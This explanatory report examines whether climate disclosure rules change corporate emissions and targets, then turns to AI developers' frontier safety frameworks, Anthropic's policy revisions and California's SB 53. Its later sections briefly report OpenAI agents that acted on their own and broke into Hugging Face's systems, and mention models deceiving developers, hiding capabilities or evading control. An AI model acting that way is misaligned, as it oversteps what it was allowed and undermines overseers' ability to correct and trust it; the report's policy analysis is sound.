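Critics of climate reporting also say that companies rarely changed their commitments after they began to disclose. This could mean that disclosure did not lead companies to set or tighten targets, that companies did not keep the targets they had, or that their emissions did not fall. The evidence on setting targets is thin and indirect. Many companies dropped or loosened their targets, and hardly anyone noticed. But after a 2013 rule made a group of British industrial companies publish an emissions total, they cut their direct emissions by about 8 percent relative to other European companies, although the gap closed after about two years.

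### Whether disclosure led companies to set targets

Targets spread quickly in the same years as climate reporting. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate Net Zero Targets*, studied nearly 2,000 large companies, most in high-emission industries, and found that pledges to reach net zero emissions by about mid-century rose from 34 in 2019 to 1,276 in 2024. But governments were also adopting net-zero laws in those years, and large investors were backing the pledges, so the rise alone does not show what disclosure contributed.

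Dietz and Hastreiter used data on 13 climate management practices to examine which companies made a net-zero pledge the following year. The data came from the Transition Pathway Initiative, an investor-led project that assesses companies. Some of the practices are disclosures, such as publishing Scope 1 and 2 emissions, while others are internal, such as putting a price on carbon when planning investments. A more direct test would compare the number of new targets set by companies that had to disclose with the number set by similar companies that did not have to.

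Among companies in the same sector, each additional practice was associated with a 2.4-point higher chance of a pledge the next year. When Dietz and Hastreiter compared each company with itself over time, the number of practices no longer predicted a pledge, but a score that gives rare practices more weight still did. A practice found at one company in ten counts about 22 times as much in that score as one found at nine in ten, so common disclosures hardly affect it. Companies therefore seem to pledge after they adopt more demanding practices, not simply after they start publishing basic figures. But the score combines disclosure with management, so it cannot isolate the effect of either.

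Robinson and colleagues found that American companies became more likely to publish targets after shareholders sued a competitor over its environmental disclosures. Some of those companies may have set their targets before the lawsuit and published them only afterward.

### What became of the targets for 2020

Expired targets are the best evidence of whether companies meet their targets. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, traced 1,041 companies that had reported a 2020 target in the CDP's voluntary climate questionnaire. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of a company's Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions.

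| Outcome | All companies | Countries with mandatory environmental disclosure | Countries without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 (60.8%) | 425 (56.7%) | 208 (71.5%) |
| Failed | 88 (8.5%) | 69 (9.2%) | 19 (6.5%) |
| Disappeared | 320 (30.7%) | 256 (34.1%) | 64 (22.0%) |

A target "disappeared" if the company that set it had not disclosed the outcome by 2021. The airline Finnair similarly did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements for that year, and had meanwhile set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*.

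Some companies that dropped a 2020 target replaced it with a more ambitious one, so a dropped target is not always a failed one. But for dropped targets that covered total emissions, Jiang and colleagues could calculate the outcome from the companies' own figures, and 63.2 percent of these companies would have missed their targets. If the same share applied to all 320 companies that dropped targets, about 28 percent of the whole sample would have missed, instead of the 8.5 percent that visibly failed. The pandemic explains few of the dropped targets, because only 15 percent disappeared in 2020.

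Companies in countries with mandatory disclosure met their targets less often, mainly because more of their targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these companies may face more pressure to succeed, so quietly dropping a target harms them less than missing it. Alternatively, companies elsewhere may report successes that would not hold up if checked. The countries also differ in ways besides their disclosure rules, such as their legal systems, and companies in common-law countries met their targets more often. A general duty to disclose environmental information also does not necessarily require a company to report what happened to a target.

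A company may meet an emissions target that had no effect on its emissions. *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* (2025) points out that a company already expecting its emissions to fall can set a target that matches its forecast, and that some companies choose targets they can meet within a year.

Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of these reports acknowledged the failure. The media covered three of the failures, all at companies that had acknowledged them. Twelve companies issued press releases about their 2020 results. All 12 had met their targets, and all received media coverage.

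Jiang and colleagues found no significant fall in share prices, environmental ratings or media sentiment after companies missed their targets, and no significant rise in environmental shareholder proposals. Yet the companies' environmental ratings and media coverage had improved when they first announced the targets. Companies therefore seem to have kept the benefit of announcing a target whether or not they met it. This is close to cheap talk in the game-theoretic sense, even though the targets were specific enough for outsiders to check.

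The sample had only 88 failures, so the researchers could have overlooked a modest penalty. Two of the three companies whose failures made the news, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, had the missed target in the headline, and their shares did 4 to 6 percent worse than expected over the days around the article. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that investors may react when they are told about a missed target, in which case the penalty would fall on the companies that admit failure.

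### Targets that companies revise before the deadline

Companies can also change a target before it expires. In September 2026, Harvard's Salata Institute launched a database that tracks targets from 2000 to 2024 among companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers most of the American stock market. Market Business News' *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* reports that 83 percent of the companies that had announced an emissions target revised it before the target year. About 42 percent of the revisions made the target less ambitious, 44 percent left it equally ambitious and 15 percent made it more ambitious. The number of companies with climate targets fell from 1,135 in 2023 to 1,056 in 2024.

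The consultancy PwC found a more encouraging result for 2025, when 82 percent of disclosing companies held or accelerated their targets, according to OneStop ESG's *PwC Finds 82% of Companies Hold or Accelerate Climate Targets*. PwC's figure covers one year and Harvard's covers each target's whole life, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. If the other 18 percent weakened their targets, and a random 18 percent did so every year, about 63 percent of companies would have weakened a target at least once within five years.

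The number of companies with climate targets can also rise while established companies weaken or drop their commitments. The SBTi, which checks targets against climate science, had validated near-term targets for 9,764 companies, including small firms, by the end of 2025, 40 percent more than a year earlier (SBTi, 2026). It has also removed the commitments of more than 200 companies, including Microsoft and Unilever, from its list, according to Stone's *'Commitment removed'*. Many of the largest American financial firms have left net-zero alliances, and some global energy companies have cut back their emissions targets, according to Dewey.

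EHS Today's *Net Zero Commitments Continue* (2026) reports that 64 percent of the listed companies that the Net Zero Tracker follows have a net-zero target, a share that has hardly changed in a year. But the share can stay the same even when companies weaken their targets. *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) describes companies that keep their original pledge but quietly change what it covers.

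Many of the companies that still have targets are making little progress. Among S&P 500 companies with Scope 1 targets, 58 percent reported flat or rising Scope 1 emissions since 2021, according to the Conference Board's *84% of Big US Companies Have Climate Targets* (2026). The figure was 62 percent for Scope 3 and 40 percent for Scope 2 emissions, which can fall without any effort by the company if the electricity grid becomes cleaner. Measuring from 2021 makes the record look worse for companies such as airlines, because the pandemic was still reducing their business that year. Still, only 24 percent of the sustainability executives polled were fully confident that their companies would meet their goals.

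### Emissions after a net-zero pledge

Most net-zero pledges are for 2050, so it is too early to know whether companies will meet them. Dietz and Hastreiter instead examined whether companies behaved differently in the years after making a pledge. They matched companies that had pledged with companies that had not yet done so but were similar in size, emissions, region, industry and climate management. In this matched sample of 960 companies, they compared how the two groups' emissions changed between 2015 and 2023.

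Before the pledges, emissions in the two groups moved similarly. Afterwards, the companies that had pledged tended to emit less, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell a modest cut from no cut. klementoninvesting, in *About those net zero targets*, reads the charts as showing emissions about 15 percent lower three years after a pledge. A cut of that size would be substantial, so the study is only weak evidence that pledges achieve nothing, though it does make an immediate, dramatic change unlikely.

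The clearest emissions cuts came from companies that pledged in 2020. Dietz and Hastreiter suggest that these early adopters either had more time to act or were more serious than the companies that followed once pledges had become normal. If time is the reason, later adopters should show similar cuts within a few years.

Dietz and Hastreiter also grouped the management practices by the TCFD's four categories. Only strategy improved after a pledge, and that improvement had begun the year before. Companies may therefore be pledging changes they have already started. Pledges had no clear effect on governance, risk management or metrics. This is partly because the study measures the difference between companies with and without pledges, and those without were catching up on basic practices such as publishing their emissions.

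### Emissions after the British rule of 2013

The strongest evidence that disclosure can change companies' conduct comes from the UK's 2013 emissions disclosure rule. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 British listed companies with 104 listed companies from other EU countries, which the rule did not cover. Most were manufacturers.

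Downar and colleagues used emissions data from the EU's emissions trading system rather than companies' annual reports. Factories in the system must surrender an allowance for each tonne they emit, so independent verifiers check their figures. The researchers took these figures for 2009 to 2018, worked out which company owned each site, and added up each company's emissions. The measurement method stayed the same throughout, so a fall after 2013 could not simply reflect a new way of counting.

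They then used a difference-in-differences design. Suppose British emissions fall from 100 to 90 after the rule, while emissions at the other companies fall from 100 to 98. The British companies end up about 8 percent below where they would have been if they had followed the others, because 90 is 8 percent less than 98. In simplified form, the regression is:

**log(emissions) = company effect + year effect + industry trend + other factors + b × (British company after the rule)**

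The company effect removes lasting differences between companies, and the year effect removes shocks that affected all of them, such as a recession. For individual sites, *b* was −0.082, which means emissions were about 8 percent lower (1 − e^(−0.082) = 0.079). The estimate for whole companies was similar.

The companies' emissions also fell by about 10 percent relative to sales, which suggests that they did not cut emissions only by producing less. The researchers excluded sites that shut, so the result does not depend on factory closures. When they counted closures as an effect of the rule, the estimated cut rose to about a quarter. They also excluded power stations because Britain introduced an extra carbon charge for electricity producers in 2013. The companies' gross margins did not change significantly after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

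An 8 percent cut is surprising because anyone could already look up each site's emissions in a public register, and more than two thirds of the British companies were already reporting voluntarily to the CDP. The rule added a single total for each company in its annual report, which the board must approve and auditors must review. Directors can be fined if they are reckless about compliance. Downar and colleagues compare the effect to a pillory, because customers, employees and investors no longer had to piece the figure together, which gave managers more reason to reduce it.

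British companies' emissions fell as soon as the rule applied, but they stayed lower for only about two years before the two groups converged. The British companies may have made a few cheap cuts earlier than the others did. A two-year dip still reduces total emissions, but a reader who sees only the 8 percent average could easily mistake it for a permanent cut.

The sample also contains only one country with the new rule, as does the evidence on France's Article 173. This is a weakness because the usual significance tests tend to overstate the certainty of a result when a rule applies in only one country.

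The 2013 law also required companies to write about environmental matters more broadly, and Downar and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the fall in emissions. They cite two other studies that found cuts after the British rule, but any problem peculiar to Britain would affect those studies too. They also cite more independent evidence from the United States, where Tomar (2019) found that emissions fell after the government required large facilities to report theirs to the Environmental Protection Agency.

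### Whether the emissions moved to suppliers

The British rule covers Scopes 1 and 2 but not Scope 3, so a company can lower its reported emissions by outsourcing polluting work. A manufacturer that closes its own foundry and buys castings from abroad will report lower emissions, even if the foreign foundry burns more coal. The fall in emissions relative to sales does not rule out outsourcing, because the manufacturer still sells the same products.

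Deng, Hung and Wang (2024), in *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains*, tested for such a shift by comparing 321 British companies with 522 from other European countries. After the rule, the British companies' Scope 1 and 2 emissions fell relative to the others', but their suppliers' estimated emissions rose by 4.3 percent, so the total hardly changed. A small percentage rise can cancel a larger percentage cut because a company's suppliers often emit more than it does. For example, if a company emits 100 tonnes and its suppliers emit 200, an 8 percent cut by the company removes 8 tonnes, and a 4.3 percent rise among the suppliers adds 8.6.

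The Scope 3 data are the weak point because fewer than 6 percent of the companies disclosed these emissions. Most figures are therefore a data vendor's estimates, and such estimates depend largely on a company's size, growth and industry. If British companies grew faster, their estimated supplier emissions could rise even if their actual supplier emissions did not.

Deng and colleagues therefore also looked at the suppliers' own direct emissions. These rose among the British companies' foreign suppliers but not among the comparison group's. British suppliers, which had to publish their own emissions under the same rule, cut theirs. The rise was larger among foreign suppliers that had a long relationship with the British customer or few other customers, as one would expect if customers were pushing emissions onto firms with little bargaining power. This is better evidence of a shift than the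 vendor's estimates, although it covers only listed suppliers.

Jouvenot and Krueger (2021), whom Deng and colleagues cite, found no change in Scope 3 emissions after the same rule. Their British sample contained only companies that had already been reporting voluntarily, which may have had less to hide. The 24 companies that Downar and colleagues studied are also a much narrower group than the 321 here. The two studies together therefore do not show that the emissions behind the 8 percent cut moved abroad, but they leave the cut's effect on global emissions in doubt.

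A rule that covered Scope 3 would remove much of the incentive to shift emissions. Deng and colleagues cite evidence that suppliers cut their direct emissions after a major customer began to disclose its Scope 3 figures. But the UK government left Scope 3 out of the 2013 rule because of the cost to business, and a figure based mainly on estimates would be less effective for publicly shaming companies.

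### What fund managers did with their holdings

Disclosure could also work through investors, who may sell polluting companies' shares when they have to publish what they own. New Zealand's mandate covered fund managers as well as companies. Gehricke and colleagues compared managers that had to report with others that did not. After the mandate took effect, the reporting managers' portfolios became less carbon-intensive relative to the others', and their sustainability ratings from the research firm Morningstar rose. The results were more mixed for the period after parliament passed the law in 2021.

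A fund can lower its portfolio's average emissions intensity without reducing any company's emissions. Suppose a fund has half its money in a cement maker that emits 500 tonnes per million dollars of revenue, and half in a software company that emits 10. The fund's average intensity is 255. If it sells the cement shares to another investor and buys more of the software company, its average falls to 10, but the cement maker emits as much as before. The sale reduces emissions only if enough investors do the same to make it harder for the cement maker to raise money, or if its managers cut emissions to win investors back.

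Gehricke and colleagues say it is too early to test whether the mandate reduced companies' emissions. New Zealand has since taken investment schemes out of the regime, which will also make it harder to learn whether the change in fund holdings would have lasted.

### Vague commitments and emissions growth

If vague commitments are a sign of insincerity, companies that make more of them should cut their emissions less. Bingler and colleagues tested this with the Cheap Talk Index. From 2017 to 2020, companies with a higher index had faster growth in total emissions across all three scopes (coefficient 0.32, p < 0.001). If the presentation expresses growth as a fraction, a company with an index 0.1 higher increased its emissions about 3 percentage points a year faster. Over 2010 to 2020 as a whole, there was no detectable link (coefficient −0.02, p = 0.86).

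The later years make up about 42 percent of the observations. If every observation counted equally, the coefficient for 2010 to 2016 would have to be about −0.26 for the whole-decade coefficient to be near zero. Companies with vaguer commitments would then have had slower emissions growth in those years. This calculation is rough, but a reliable sign of insincerity should not change direction halfway through the decade. Perhaps vague wording came to mean something different after the Paris Agreement, when more companies felt obliged to make promises.

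The link is also weaker for the emissions that companies control most directly. For Scopes 1 and 2 from 2017 to 2020, one version of the regression gave a coefficient of 0.07 (p = 0.28) and another gave 0.13 (p = 0.01). Much of the result for total emissions therefore seems to come from Scope 3, where reported growth may only mean that a company has started counting more of its suppliers. Bingler and colleagues adjusted for country, sector and year, but not for each company's growth. A fast-growing company might emit more and also be less sure what it can promise.

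### Whether a required number works better than a required narrative

The British result suggests that companies change their conduct more when they must publish a comparable number than when they must describe their plans. Managers can try to improve a number, and outsiders can use it to rank companies. Downar and colleagues cite another example, from the United States, where mines became safer after their owners had to include accidents and safety citations in their annual reports, even though regulators already published the same information elsewhere.

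But one study they cite does not fit this pattern. China required some companies to publish broad social responsibility reports, without a standard set of figures, and wastewater and sulphur dioxide emissions fell in the cities where these companies were based. Narrative reports may be enough when the harm is local, because people living near a factory can smell its fumes and complain to officials. The harm from greenhouse gases is spread across the world, so people may not press a company to act until it publishes a more conspicuous figure.

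Rules that require numbers may also appear more effective than narrative ones because their effects are easier to measure. To detect an effect on emissions, researchers need consistent figures from before and after a rule, and these exist mainly where regulators already required companies to measure something. Narrative mandates such as New Zealand's are also too recent for a fair comparison, and their effect on emissions is largely unknown.

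The British companies differed from the others in ways besides publishing an emissions figure. They already had to measure their emissions for the trading system. They received most of their allowances free but could sell any they did not need, so they had probably identified some cheap ways to cut emissions. Their directors also faced fines. Publishing a figure without audits, penalties or a carbon price might have had much less effect.

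California could provide a better test. One of its laws requires companies with at least $500 million in revenue to describe their climate risks, and another requires those with at least $1 billion to report their emissions. According to Dewey, the first risk reports are narratives that do not quantify possible financial effects. A court has paused enforcement of the risk-reporting law. The state set August 2026 as the first deadline for Scope 1 and 2 emissions figures. If both laws take effect, researchers could compare companies just below $1 billion in revenue, which would only have to describe their risks, with companies just above it, which would also have to report their emissions.

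## What AI developers publish about catastrophic risk

AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, in which they state which capabilities or risks they treat as catastrophic, how they test for them and what they will do about them. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The TCFD gave companies a template for reporting climate risk, but AI developers write most of their own definitions, tests and remedies. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it.

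### One threshold and its mitigations

In most frameworks, the developer promises to take certain precautions if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets such a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic worries that this automation could make AI improve so quickly that other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, arrive before anyone is ready for them.

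The threshold can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, for which Anthropic has three conditions:

1. AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained pace Anthropic has seen without such help. It is enough for Anthropic to expect this.
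2. Automated research could plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate even more.

Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Two such years make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the pace of progress has doubled when developers achieve an 81-fold gain in one year.

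Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of how its models behave, and public reports on the results. It does not promise to stop or slow development. Anthropic recommends a stronger standard for the whole industry, under which a developer would have to argue convincingly that even a government's hackers could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, but it writes that it "cannot commit to following" such recommendations unilaterally.

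Anthropic also chooses the baseline, the measure of progress and the evidence, and decides whether the threshold has been met. It can change the definition, as it did in July 2026. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because it doesn't suggest that progress is about to accelerate sharply. That judgment of the danger is reasonable, but an outsider could not have predicted it from the word "double".

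Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the evidence pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

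On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on forecasts about future models rather than observations of current ones. Zinner points out that some of the forecasts are not public, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic also said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications".

### What California requires

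California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

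Developers have much more freedom over how they respond to that risk. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches a list of topics, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the use of outside assessors, model security and the risks from using its models internally. The section sets no minimum standard for most of these, so a developer could set a capability threshold far too high and still cover the topic.

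Because the law requires developers to "comply with" their own frameworks, a developer that breaks a promise in its framework may break the law, even though the law never required it to make that promise.

The developer may also change the framework, which it must review at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The law therefore lets a developer weaken its promises without a regulator's approval, as long as it publishes its reasons.

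SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also banned from making such statements about whether they follow their framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

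A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For any developer above the revenue threshold, one fine is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework. A court would have to decide whether each broken promise counts separately and what a vague promise requires.

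The EU's AI Act also puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. New York's RAISE Act is closer to California's law and also requires large developers to publish a framework. It was signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027.

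### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it is willing to accept. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion if it ignores the matter and 100 percent if it meets the highest possible standard. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

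The overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 percent and a median of 18 percent. The researchers then built a composite from the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion, and it scored 54 percent overall.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best single company | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
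| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The composite helps rebut companies' claims that stronger promises are impractical, because at least one competitor has already made each promise in it. The gap is widest for governance, where AI companies can copy practices such as internal audits from other industries. The composite scores lowest for analysis, where the necessary science may not exist yet. No company scored even 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many frameworks used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them.

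Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, so a score of 18 percent doesn't mean that a company takes 18 percent of the precautions it should. A company could score badly despite good unpublished practices, or score well while ignoring its promises. The researchers cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework had promised. They also checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could get a high mark for defining a threshold that no dangerous model would ever reach.

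The scores also depend on the researchers' judgment and choice of criteria. They gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 21 percent, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave them 20 and 5 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

The scores also do not measure specificity as the Cheap Talk Index does, because a framework loses marks for every missing topic, even if each promise it contains has a number and a date. But the two measures overlap partly, because the scores penalize phrases such as "may consider". Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

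### How Anthropic's policy changed

The assessment covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. Some of the loosening began earlier, in version 2.0 (October 2024), which lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six and dropped a fixed safety margin between current models and the next threshold. Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of policy changes that its latest evaluations had been three days late under the old rule and that some had not been designed to establish the required margin. It argued that the rushed schedule had made the tests worse, which may be right, but the rule's precision also made the lateness obvious.

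Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the measures weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language. The table compares version 2.2 with the latest version, 3.4.

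| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Don't train or deploy | Delay only in certain scenarios that depend on competitors |
| Security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended to the whole industry |
| First threshold for automated AI research | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Models can replace the entire research staff, or progress doubles |
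| Overall assessment of risk | No regular report | Risk Report every three to six months |

In one scenario for delay, Anthropic has built or will soon build a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. It would then delay until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This scenario may never arise, because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. In another scenario, all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures, and Anthropic would have to match them.

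On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but wrote that a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Crossing the old threshold would have obliged Anthropic to publish a case that it had reduced the risk of misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) to an acceptable level. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic no longer commits to producing such a case. However, it had already published a report on the model's sabotage risk, despite judging that the model had not crossed the threshold. It also declared the higher threshold met within nine months, so it can't have raised the threshold simply to avoid ever reaching it.

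In return, version 3.0 added two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security and safety work, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". Risk Reports cover the company's models together, including some that only its staff use, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists ways the argument could be wrong. Critics can challenge specific claims like these much more easily than a general assurance that the models are safe.

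Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version is heavily redacted. Anthropic decides whether these conditions are met. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' case

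Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models could pass quick tests of biological knowledge without showing that they would help someone make a weapon. Governments had done less than it had hoped. And it could not meet some of the higher requirements alone. The research organisation RAND, for instance, had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it argued that this would defeat the purpose.

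The policy also argues that if Anthropic stopped and less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive making a similar point, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument holds only if Anthropic is more careful than its competitors and a pause would not influence them. A company that stopped work worth billions of dollars would send a costly signal that it believed the danger was real, which might move governments more than another report.

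The old policy may also have discouraged honesty. Williams and Freund describe how a company has reason to find that it hasn't crossed a threshold if crossing it triggers very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic's November announcement fits this account, since the company declared the threshold met when doing so no longer required a pause. That also makes the declaration less impressive, because the company gave up less by making it.

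In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi accepts that it was better for Anthropic to announce the change than to break the old policy quietly. He still argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, which made its future promises harder to trust. Some people had presumably joined or supported the company because of those promises. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had helped develop the original idea of such policies, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The original idea was partly to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and Karnofsky argues that ambitious public goals can do this without committing a company to steps that later turn out to be unwise.

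How much Anthropic gave up depends on how binding the old promise was. Williams and Freund point to a footnote in the old policy that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The promise was therefore always conditional, though Anthropic did little to correct readers who thought otherwise. Williams and Freund were critical at first but became mildly positive, because Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards and added more reporting. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the reporting. They are also concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

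Anthropic has since done more than its policy requires. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, and was moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and calls for laws that would bind every developer. The delay is good evidence that a developer with weak written promises can still act cautiously, but outsiders could not have predicted it from the policy, which does not oblige Anthropic to do it again.

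### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy its "voluntary framework". To meet its legal duties, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI published a similar document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The new framework applies the relevant parts of the older one to legal requirements.

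Companies have an innocent reason to keep a voluntary policy separate from the document they write for the law. California and the EU define the risks differently, and a company may not want to rewrite its main policy whenever a legislature changes a definition. But SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its "frontier AI framework", and a company can argue that this means only the document it wrote for the law. It could then put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy, where breaking them might not violate that requirement. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to both documents.

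Critics say the legal documents are weaker. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, charged that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment, the use of models by the company's own staff. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including supporting SB 53 and delaying a powerful model called Mythos. The list is relevant to whether Anthropic cares about safety, but it doesn't answer Calvin's claim about the framework.

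OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar limit. Its processes for assessing and mitigating risk apply to models OpenAI has released, and to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. Yet OpenAI's most serious publicly known incidents in 2026 involved agents that acted on their own, including some that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

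### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent complaint under SB 53's adherence duty depended on the wording of one promise. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or hiding what it can do. It argued that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without them.

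OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on tests and the judgment of internal experts, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

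The two sides therefore disagreed about the rule more than about the model. OpenAI needed the safeguards if High cybersecurity capability is enough to require them. If the rule also requires long-range autonomy, OpenAI needed them only if its tests were wrong. Outsiders learned which interpretation OpenAI preferred only from the safety report it published with the model. A company can discover in good faith that it drafted a rule badly, but a commitment to follow an unclear rule does little to constrain the company if it can decide what the rule means once the rule becomes inconvenient.

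The complaint does not seem to have led to a ruling, though California sued OpenAI in November 2026. In the remarks quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the attorney general spoke of the Hugging Face breach and about 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Those remarks don't establish what the Preparedness Framework required in February.

### OpenAI's changes later in 2026

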